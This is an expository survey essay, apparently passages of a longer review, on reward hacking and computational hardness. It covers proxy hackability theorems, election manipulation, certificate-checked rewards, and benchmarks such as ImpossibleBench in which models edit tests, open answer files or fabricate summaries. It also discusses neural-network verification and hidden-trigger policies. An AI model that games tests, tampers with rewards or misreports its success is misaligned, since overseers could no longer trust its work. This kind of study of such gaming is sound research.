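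Better tests help, but even if new tests reject 99% of the gamed responses, the remaining ones still outnumber the honest ones by ten to one. Under the formula for π*, a slightly lower reward for gamed responses would have a larger effect. A reward of 0.86 instead of 1 would make the two kinds about equally common, because exp(0.14/0.02) is about 1,100. But the designer has to be able to recognise gamed responses to give them a lower reward.

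This calculation does not depend on the task's complexity class. A harder task would lower the honest rate, and the gamed share would rise unless the gamed rate fell by as much.

### Proxies that cannot mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimise by any method. They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

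One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice for each room is all-or-nothing. The kitchen is worth only 1, so it can't outweigh a room that the proxy rewards.

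If the robot can act at random, however, the proxy and the true reward rank some policies in opposite orders. Cleaning the attic half the time earns ½ under both, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem applies when the available policies include an open set, which means some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. If the true reward and the proxy are unhackable on these policies, then either they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers both the set of all policies and the set of policies that are nearly optimal under a given reward, so excluding bad policies does not avoid the result.

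Their second theorem is more hopeful. For any true reward and any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The original statement required only that two of the policies differ in their visit counts, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the visit counts do not all lie on a straight line. The condition is necessary because the visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and a proxy can only rank two policies the same way as the true reward, the opposite way, which makes it hackable, or equally, which makes it constant. The correction is minor, because sets like this are easy to exclude.

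Both theorems are about whether a misordered pair *exists*. Neither involves running time, so they don't show how hard the pair is to find or whether training would reach it. Suppose a proxy gives the correct reward for cleaning, plus a bonus of a million for typing a password that matches a given hash. This proxy is hackable in the same sense as the reward for flipping the Lego block, but if the password is long and random, no feasible training run will find it.

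Someone who knows both the true reward and the proxy can often find two policies that they rank in opposite order, without finding the best policy. The proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the gradients of a policy's value under each reward. Where these gradients point in different directions, solving two linear equations gives a change to the policy that raises one value and lowers the other. Making a small change in that direction gives one policy of the pair, and making a small change in the opposite direction gives the other. But the difference between the two policies may be tiny, and training on the proxy alone does not search for such pairs.

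Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest that future definitions should consider how likely training is to reach misordered policies. Their definition also counts a proxy as hackable in harmless cases, where a valuable behaviour earns little proxy reward. For example, a dishwashing proxy may give little reward for solving climate change, but they observe that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that.

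### Gaming as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that gaming is inevitable, in that any optimised agent will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation does not cover. Their five axioms are that quality has several dimensions, that an evaluation has fewer, that the agent responds to the evaluation, that its effort is limited, and that combining tools creates new dimensions of quality.

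In their model, the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The weight it gives to dimension i is

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it,
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not,

where wᵢ is the designer's weight, rᵢ is the weight in the reward, and λ is the degree to which the reward drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose there are two dimensions that the designer values equally at 1, the evaluation covers one of them with a reward weight of 1, λ is ½, and quality is the square root of effort. The agent's weights are then 1 and ½. It puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension instead of 50%, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible.

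This is a reasonable picture of how effort shifts towards what an evaluation measures, and the economists Holmström and Milgrom described the same effect in 1991. But the model can't be used to determine whether hardness prevents gaming, because it assumes that the agent behaves as if it had solved its effort problem exactly. Wang and Huang add this assumption separately from their axioms. Finding an exploit therefore takes no computation in the model. The model also has nothing like the flipped Lego block, because every unit of effort produces something the designer values.

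Besides the axioms, the conclusion depends on the assumption that uncovered dimensions contribute nothing to the reward. Without that assumption, the second axiom lets an evaluation combine the dimensions by any formula that produces fewer numbers than there are dimensions. One such formula adds up every dimension into a single score using the designer's own weights, and an agent that maximised that score would do exactly what the designer wanted.

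Wang and Huang argue that gaming gets worse without limit as agents get more tools, because the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. This argument depends on distortion increasing as the share of dimensions that evaluation covers falls. They attribute that claim to their first proposition, but the proposition does not state it.

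In the example above, the opposite happens. Fourteen tools that all interact in pairs give at least 105 dimensions. With exactly 105, if the evaluation covers only one, the agent puts 3.7% of its effort into that dimension instead of 1%, and total quality is less than 0.5% below the best possible. If the evaluation covered nothing, all the agent's weights would shrink by the same factor and there would be no distortion.

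None of this makes their prediction about tools false in practice, but they report no experiments, so it is untested. They exempt tasks where the evaluation covers every dimension and mention formal verification as a possible case.

### Elections that are hard to manipulate

Decades ago, voting researchers proposed NP-hardness as a protection against gaming. In an example from Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, three voters each vote for one candidate, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. One voter has chosen A and another B. The third likes C best, then B, then A. An honest vote for C produces a three-way tie, which A wins, so this voter does better by voting for B. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that such situations exist under every rule that picks a single winner from three or more candidates, unless the rule is a dictatorship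 or some candidate can never win.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked whether manipulating an election could be possible in principle but too hard to compute. For many common voting rules, the computation is easy, even when the ballot is a full ranking. A voter who wants candidate C to win puts C first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking C. If at some place no remaining candidate can, then no ballot would have made C win.

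This greedy method fails for second-order Copeland, a voting rule similar to ones chess federations have used to break ties. Each candidate's score is the number of pairwise contests they win, and a tie goes to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving one candidate up the ballot can therefore raise the scores of others.

Bartholdi and colleagues prove that manipulating this rule is NP-hard by turning a logical formula into an election. The election has a candidate for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation. Each variable is tied with its negation until the manipulator's ballot decides the contest, and the loser counts as true. Each clause candidate has beaten the three candidates for its literals and can catch up with the manipulator's favourite only if all three win their remaining contests. The favourite therefore wins outright exactly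 when every clause contains a literal that lost and so counts as true. Finding a ballot that achieves this is as hard as SAT, even though counting the votes is easy.

Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that this protects only the worst case. They would have preferred the dependable hardness of cryptography, and they wrote that good heuristics for manipulation would weaken the practical value of their idea. Later researchers proved hardness for better-known rules and also found such heuristics:

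| Rule | Worst case | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Single transferable vote (eliminates the weakest candidate in each round) | NP-hard for one voter | An exponential-time algorithm was often quick in experiments, even with hundreds of candidates |
| Borda (gives points for each place on the ballot) | Easy for one voter, NP-hard for two | A greedy method needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum |
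| Veto with weighted votes (fewest last places wins) | NP-hard for a coalition, even with three candidates | Easy in experiments, except in artificial, nearly tied elections |

The weighted veto rule is computationally hard to manipulate because a coalition may have to divide its votes almost evenly between two rivals. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete, but it is easy when the numbers are small.

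Conitzer and Walsh also describe a result for a very large class of voting rules. Under certain assumptions about how votes are distributed, a coalition that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters almost never has the power to change the outcome, while one that grows faster almost always does.

Other results concern manipulation by a single voter. For three candidates, Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan proved in *A quantitative version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for three alternatives* that a random manipulation by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. Mossel and Rácz (2011) extended the theory to any number of candidates in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. They showed that if a rule is far from every non-manipulable rule,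 a random set of ballots is manipulable with probability at least one over a polynomial in the numbers of voters and candidates.

These theorems leave some room for the original idea. One over a polynomial can be small, and real ballots are not uniformly random, though the structure in real preferences often, though not always, makes manipulation easier. Researchers have also made rules harder to manipulate, for example by adding an elimination round before the main vote. But an NP-hardness proof by itself turned out to be weak evidence that voters could not manipulate an election in practice.

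Hardness is also better suited to protecting elections than AI training. An honest voter only has to report a preference, so only a manipulator has to solve a hard problem. When the intended task in AI training is hard, an honest solver has to do the hard computation, while an exploit may avoid it entirely.

### Rewards that only a solution can earn

Hardness protects a reward better when the reward depends on a certificate that a program can check exactly, such as a satisfying assignment. Suppose the reward is 1 for an assignment that satisfies the given formula and 0 for anything else. If the checker is correct, the only way to get the reward is to supply a solution, so getting it is as hard as solving the formula. In the worked example above, this reward would reduce the gamed share from 99.9% to zero.

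The checker does have to be correct. Suppose it reads a list of literals and accepts a clause if any of the clause's literals is on the list, but never checks the list for contradictions. A model can then submit every variable together with its negation:

x₁, not x₁, x₂, not x₂, x₃, not x₃, …

This list passes for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones. The exploit takes one line to write, and the hardness of SAT does not prevent it.

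The certificate also works only for the answer "satisfiable". Most complexity theorists do not expect every unsatisfiable formula to have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. If the designer rewards the answer "unsatisfiable" without requiring a proof, a model can give that answer whenever it fails to find a solution.

Even a perfect checker certifies only that the solution meets the stated constraints. A timetable may satisfy every rule in the formula and still give one teacher all the late classes, because nobody wrote a rule against it. A model trained on a fixed set of formulas can also simply memorise their solutions. Many other goals have no certificate, including claims about how a program behaves on all inputs.

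Cryptography can protect the path from the reward program to the training program. Skalse and colleagues describe reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example by changing the memory that stores it. The reward program can prevent some tampering by attaching a code to each reward. It computes the code by applying a pseudorandom function with a secret key to the response, the reward and a serial number. The training program has the same key and rejects any reward whose code is wrong.

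This protection relies on average-case hardness, because the key is random and forgery has to be hard for nearly every key. An agent could see millions of valid codes and still be unable to compute a new one, for the same reason that no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function. If the codes are 128 bits long, a trillion random guesses succeed with probability about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The serial number stops the agent from reusing an old reward. The protection also requires that the agent cannot read the key or make the reward program sign rewards the agent chooses, and no hardness assumption can guarantee either condition.

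A valid signature shows that the reward program produced the number, but not that the number measures what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model mistakenly gave it a high reward. If the rewards had been signed, that reward would still have had a valid signature.

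## What happens to gaming when the intended task is too hard

The previous section's example used invented rates, with a model solving a task honestly once in a million responses and gaming it once in a thousand. Several groups have measured how often real models game difficult or impossible tasks. Most test finished models, whose behaviour reflects what their earlier training rewarded. A few vary the difficulty during training.

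### Harder versions of the same task

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text games so that a program could record each time a model used one. While it plays, the model can browse a small set of files, including one that contains the answer and another that contains the game's source code, which has a bug. Opening the answer file or using the bug counts as gaming.

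They varied the difficulty of three games. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden five-letter word and gets feedback on each letter. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 board until they are in order.

| Game | What changes | Easiest level | Hardest level |
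|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 |

Five models played three games ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for 750 runs in all. For most models and games, the gaming rate rose steadily with difficulty. Ten runs are too few to measure any single rate well. If a model games the task in three of ten runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The evidence for a trend is that the same pattern appeared in many combinations of model and game.

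Roth and colleagues also ran 12 models on 21 games at fixed settings, this time letting each model play three games in a row. On average, models gamed in 17.2% of these runs, ranging from 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Differences in how hard the games were for each model do not fully explain this range. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest win rate of any model in games where it didn't use an exploit, 39.6%, but it gamed in only 9.0% of runs. GLM-5.1 won 56.9% of such games and gamed in 25.9% of runs.

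Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared standard and hard versions of practical computer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, misleading extra material, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. The available exploits are the same in both. All 13 models gamed the hard versions more often:

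| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when the honest solution becomes complicated enough compared with the shortcut. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the increase in exploits is not statistically significant, so the conclusion depends on exploits increasing in all the models.

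A simpler explanation for part of the increase is that hard tasks take more steps, which gives a model more opportunities to game them. A successful honest run typically took 12 tool calls (commands the model issues) on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. If each call carried the same small risk of gaming in both versions, an average rate of 4.6% over 12 calls would become 8.6% over 23, close to the 9.2% that Thaman found. This explanation works fairly well for the models that game most often, but less well for GPT-4o, whose rate should have risen only from 0.9% to 1.7%.

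The hard versions also add hidden checks, so their higher rates of gaming may partly reflect the model's uncertainty about its work instead of the amount of work. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, gaming rose sharply at chains of five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader scores on criteria the model can't see, and Thaman thinks shortcuts become more attractive when a model can't check its own work.

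### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so that a model cannot pass honestly. If the instructions imply that f(2) is 4, for example, a "one-off" task has a test that requires 5. A "conflicting" task keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so no ordinary function can pass both. The model is told in the prompt to follow the instructions and not to edit the tests, so every pass counts as gaming and the ideal score is zero.

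On 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of bug fixes in real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions. It passed 54% of the conflicting versions, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The rates were much lower on 103 tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on these rates. The main results use a strict prompt that tells the model to stop and explain the problem if a test is flawed. Zhong and colleagues compared it with looser prompts, and also tried letting the model end the task by flagging it for a human. On the conflicting tasks they found:

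| Change | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

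The tasks were equally impossible before and after each change. Without the option to flag the task, a model that follows the instructions keeps submitting code and failing. The option gives it an honest way to finish, though it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Repeated failure also seems to encourage gaming. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback instead of one, the average gaming rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

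*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which do not involve programming. Three of the eight contain an impossible task. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and inventing a summary earns full marks. The other two use programming problems with one incorrect test, and the problems are easy in one setting and hard in the other. In a fourth setting, the model plays a sales agent who cannot meet a quota honestly, because the agent needs another $45,000 and the only valid sale is worth about $30,000.

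Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and the two Claude models had the lowest. Telling models that they could skip an impossible article reduced the rate in that setting to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for all the others. A similar option worked less well on the programming problems. On average across the three impossible settings, these options greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher.

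Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven of the conflicting tasks. In the 46 runs without extra social pressure, no model edited the protected tests. When a message falsely claimed that someone had authorised editing the tests, models made the edit in three of 52 runs.

This looks like a large improvement on the 2025 results, but the experiments are not comparable. Zhang told the models at the start that editing the tests was out of scope and that the tests could not be passed honestly, so the models did not have to discover this through repeated failure. Zhang also counted only edits to the tests, although Zhong and colleagues had found that GPT-5 and o3 often passed impossible tests in other ways. Zhang's groups are also small. If a model makes no edits in seven runs, its true rate could still be as high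 as about 35%.

### When easier tasks are gamed more

*ImpossibleBench* appears to contradict the studies of harder tasks in one respect. Models passed the impossible version of a SWE-bench task more often when the original task was easier. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among their eight settings, easy programming problems had one of the highest average gaming rates, and hard ones did not.

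However, the honest success rate on an impossible task is zero, whether the original was easy or hard. The original difficulty can therefore affect only how hard the task is to game. Both studies count a run as gaming only if the code passes every test, and most of the tests are still correct, so a model that adds a special case for the wrong test must still write code that passes the others. Zhong and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated project even to take a shortcut.

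Suppose a model tries to game half of all impossible tasks, whatever their difficulty. If it can satisfy the remaining tests 90% of the time on easy tasks and 20% of the time on hard ones, counting only successes gives gaming rates of 45% and 10%, even though the model tried equally often on both. Roth et al. and Thaman avoid this problem by recording exploit attempts whether or not they succeed. Their tasks also have honest solutions, so raising the difficulty makes honest work less likely to succeed but leaves the exploit as easy as before.

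A model may also be too weak to game a task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four gamed more often after the training, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings, roughly a quadrupling, and 43% in the others. The researchers note that the earlier versions often made too little progress in complicated settings to game them. Some of the increase may therefore come from greater ability, though the training could also have rewarded gaming directly. They had no access to the training runs, which would settle this.

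### Difficulty during training

Studying finished models doesn't show how the difficulty of their training tasks contributed to gaming. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports training runs on an easier set of programming problems. Gaming appeared more slowly than in the standard runs and ended up less common, and the models kept more of their real improvement. To check whether the easier runs had simply been too short for the models to learn the exploit, the researchers doubled the training from 400 to 800 steps, and the gaming rates hardly changed.

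This fits the calculation in the previous section, where training mostly reinforced gaming because honest solutions were rare. If a model solves an easy problem honestly half the time and games it once in a thousand responses, 99.8% of the rewarded responses are honest, so training mostly reinforces those.

Training on easy tasks before hard ones did not have the same benefit. In *SimHack* (2026), a study of when gaming begins during training, this order led to gaming earlier than many of the alternatives. The suggested explanation is that it concentrates the hard tasks late in training, where correct responses are scarce and compete only weakly with any exploit the model has found. Practice on easy tasks should also make later ones easier, as in the ten-digit code example, but any such effect in these runs was not enough to delay gaming.

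The same study found that drawing more responses per task can make gaming start earlier. If a model games once in 1,000 responses, a batch of 16 contains a gamed response about 1.6% of the time, while a batch of 256 contains one about 23% of the time. Rare honest solutions also turn up sooner in larger batches, so a developer who uses larger batches to make a hard task learnable also makes exploits easier to find.

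Making the exploit harder can delay gaming without preventing it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer. In some runs, the prompt gave the answer directly. In others, the model had to calculate it in one to three steps from a short expression, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, which was still easier than solving the problem. The extra steps slowed learning, but the reward eventually came close to its maximum in every version.

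### What "hard" means in these experiments

None of these studies was designed to vary computational complexity, and the three games that Roth and colleagues made harder are difficult for different reasons.

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple recursive solution. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and seven disks need 127. A program of a few lines can print them all, but a model that chooses the moves one at a time can make a mistake at each one. If it gets each move right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it solves the three-disk puzzle 93% of the time and the seven-disk puzzle only 28% of the time.

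The 15-puzzle is easy to solve by putting the tiles in place a few at a time, but Daniel Ratner and Manfred Warmuth proved in the 1980s that finding a shortest solution is NP-hard when the board can be any size. A limit on the number of turns makes this result more relevant, because it pushes the player towards short solutions. But NP-hardness concerns what happens as the board grows, and Roth and colleagues always used a 4 × 4 board, which has about 10¹³ reachable positions. They varied the difficulty only by how thoroughly they shuffled it.

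Wordle with two guesses is hard mainly because the player lacks information. The first guess can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 feedback patterns, and the player can try only one word in response to each. If the hidden word is equally likely to be any of 2,000 words, no strategy can win more than about 12% of the time, however much computation it uses.

The hardness theorems don't describe the other benchmarks well either. Thaman's hard tasks are hard mostly because they involve more data and stricter limits, not because they lack an efficient algorithm. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so more computation wouldn't help, and contradictions between their tests are easy to spot.

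Gaming therefore increased when the tested model was less likely to succeed honestly or needed more work to do so, even though the complexity class did not change. A computationally easy task can still be difficult for a model, so its easiness does not rule out gaming.

How often models game a task also depends on how difficult the exploit is. Roth and colleagues kept Wordle the same and varied how well they hid the answer file, with 30 runs per model at each of six levels. Gaming fell as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and never at any other level. Opening a file the prompt points to may not count as gaming, since a model could take the prompt as permission. The ordinary Wordle prompt does not forbid reading other files either, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might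 open one out of curiosity.

Roth and colleagues also tested whether the prompt alone could account for gaming. Explicitly banning exploits reduced the rates for every model but did not bring them to zero. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models gamed less when told this. The planted exploits make gaming easier to find than it might be elsewhere, but they cite a 2025 report by the evaluation organisation METR in which o3 gamed 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks that had no exploits planted for this purpose.

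These experiments don't show whether complexity class has any effect of its own, because none of them varied it while holding the model's honest success rate constant. Experimenters could do this with 2-SAT formulas, which are easy to solve in general, and 3-SAT formulas, which are not. They would choose formulas of each kind that a model solves honestly at the same rate and in about the same number of steps, then offer the same exploit with both. A difference in gaming rates would suggest that the class matters. They could also give the model a good SAT solver, which would leave 3-SAT NP-complete but make many of the formulas easy for the model. If gaming depends on how hard the task is for the model, it should become less common.

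## How hard it is to infer the intended goal or to check for gaming

The experiments in the previous section counted gaming in a limited number of runs. A designer would prefer a guarantee that the system will not game its objective on any input. One gamed response is enough to disprove this, but proving it requires covering every input, and there are usually too many to try. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

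Passing tests therefore doesn't rule out gaming. If a system handles 10,000 random inputs without gaming, we can be 95% confident that it games fewer than about 0.03% of such inputs. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to about 300 gamed responses a day. The estimate fails if the inputs in real use differ from the test inputs. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and is catastrophically unsafe on an untested input. The proof constructs this policy by giving it a hidden trigger that none of the tests contains. The theorem shows that passing tests never proves a system safe, but not that any particular system has such a trigger.

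### Turning a formula into a network to check

Instead of testing a network, a designer can analyse it directly, by checking whether any input in one range produces an output in another, where linear inequalities describe both ranges. If the second range contains outputs the designer wants to exclude, a "yes" means that the network can misbehave. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is as hard as SAT for ReLU networks.

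Take the three-clause formula from the first section. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For each clause, one ReLU computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − sum of the clause's literals).

With inputs of 0 and 1, y is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The output adds up the three values of y:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ or x₃ | not x₂ or not x₃ | Output |
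|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the claim "the output is always below 3" is false exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Without that restriction, the network would reach the maximum even for most unsatisfiable formulas, because setting every input to ½ satisfies any clause with two or more literals, as the last row shows. Katz and colleagues added ReLUs meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but the expression they printed also allows ½.

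Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired this part of the proof. One expression that works is max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which is the distance between x and ½. Requiring it to equal ½ leaves only 0 and 1. They also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the offending input as the short proof, but a real number may have too many digits to write down. A list of which ReLUs are active works instead, because linear programming can then find an input. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values.

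Finding a violation is NP-complete. Checking that there is none is in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is therefore enough to show that a network misbehaves, but there may be no short proof that it never does, just as there may be no short proof that a formula is unsatisfiable.

### What verifiers manage on real networks

In the worst case, a verifier has to consider both the active and inactive states of every ReLU. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and so about 10⁹⁰ combinations. For one property, the verifier finished on 41 networks, averaging about 37,000 case splits and 2.7 hours per network, and timed out on the other four. For another property, it found an input where a network contradicted the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce.

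*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes what verifiers now attempt. Thirteen tools entered the July 2026 contest, which had 3,618 checks. Of these, 186 were on the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, though some of its checks change only one pixel. One benchmark consists of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The team that proposed them shrank them to make verification easier. Large language models are also transformers, and they have billions of parameters. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge to verify.

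Even networks trained to be easy to verify can exhaust the best tools. For one of the contest's benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to resist small changes to every pixel. He then ran the tool that later won the contest on 10,000 test images per network, with 1,000 seconds for each:

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Proven accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
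| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Proven accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the tool proved that no permitted change alters the label. In the first pair, the wide network is more accurate, but its proven accuracy is lower. The extra timeouts could account for the whole difference, so the wide network may be just as robust.

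How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function. One benchmark rewrites networks to make them harder to verify without changing the function they compute. Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as in the reduction above. It is known which of these formulas are satisfiable, so the benchmark can be used to detect verifiers that give wrong answers.

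All these checks need a formal description of bad behaviour, and designers rarely have one for gaming. To prove that the robot arm in the Lego example never flips the block, the designers would have had to think of flipping and define it. If they had done that, they could have changed the reward. When the designer has an exact test of success, such as a certificate, checking each answer as it arrives is much easier than proving something about all possible answers.

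### Claims that alignment cannot be verified

Two recent papers argue from results like these that nobody can verify advanced AI. Yao's main theorem on verification is that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe, meaning that it causes no harm on any input, is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. It assumes this definition of safety and an architecture flexible enough to represent such policies.

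A second theorem nominally allows some errors but still requires perfection, because the allowed rate is below the smallest non-zero rate possible, which is 2⁻ⁿ if all n-bit inputs are equally likely. Yao argues that high-stakes systems need an error rate of at most 10⁻⁹, because even that rate would mean a failure every 11.6 days at 1,000 decisions per second. He argues that this tolerance falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

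The theorem doesn't support that claim, because its threshold shrinks as inputs get longer. For 29-bit inputs it covers a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, but a computer can test all 537 million of them. For inputs of 30 bits or more, the theorem no longer covers that tolerance. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹, provided that the test inputs resemble those in real use and the tester can recognise a failure.

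Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results matter little in practice. He answers that a capable system searches for edge cases instead of meeting inputs at random, that it may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and that one failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to care about every input, and they weaken the case for random testing. However, the theorem is about worst-case systems as well. Under standard assumptions, it implies that every efficient verifier fails on some policies, but a developer has to verify only one, and Yao does not show that a trained system would be among the hard ones. A system that someone has built to resist inspection could be, and Yao describes a policy whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key.

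*The Alignment Trap* is a single-author preprint that appears not to have been peer reviewed. Yao says a computer-checked version of its core theorems is still in progress.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger claim in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). His first theorem states that no general procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. He assumes that an AGI can run any program and modify itself without limit, and that its safety depends only on what it does.

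The proof relies partly on Rice's theorem, from 1953. For example, for any computer program P, we can build an agent that does its task honestly while running P in the background, and starts gaming if P stops. A verifier that could always determine whether such an agent ever games could also determine whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Many individual programs are still easy to judge, such as an agent that always answers "I don't know" and halts, which never runs a hidden program.

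Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that one can in principle get around Rice's theorem for a fixed finite system by checking every state it can reach, though this may take far too long. He uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can do this for all finite systems. More precisely, no algorithm can list every logical statement that is true in all finite structures.

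Gumbau Mezquita also cites Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that designers can avoid undecidability by building only systems that are guaranteed to halt. He replies that a certificate for one such system does not cover the system after it modifies itself, and that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a modification preserves safety.

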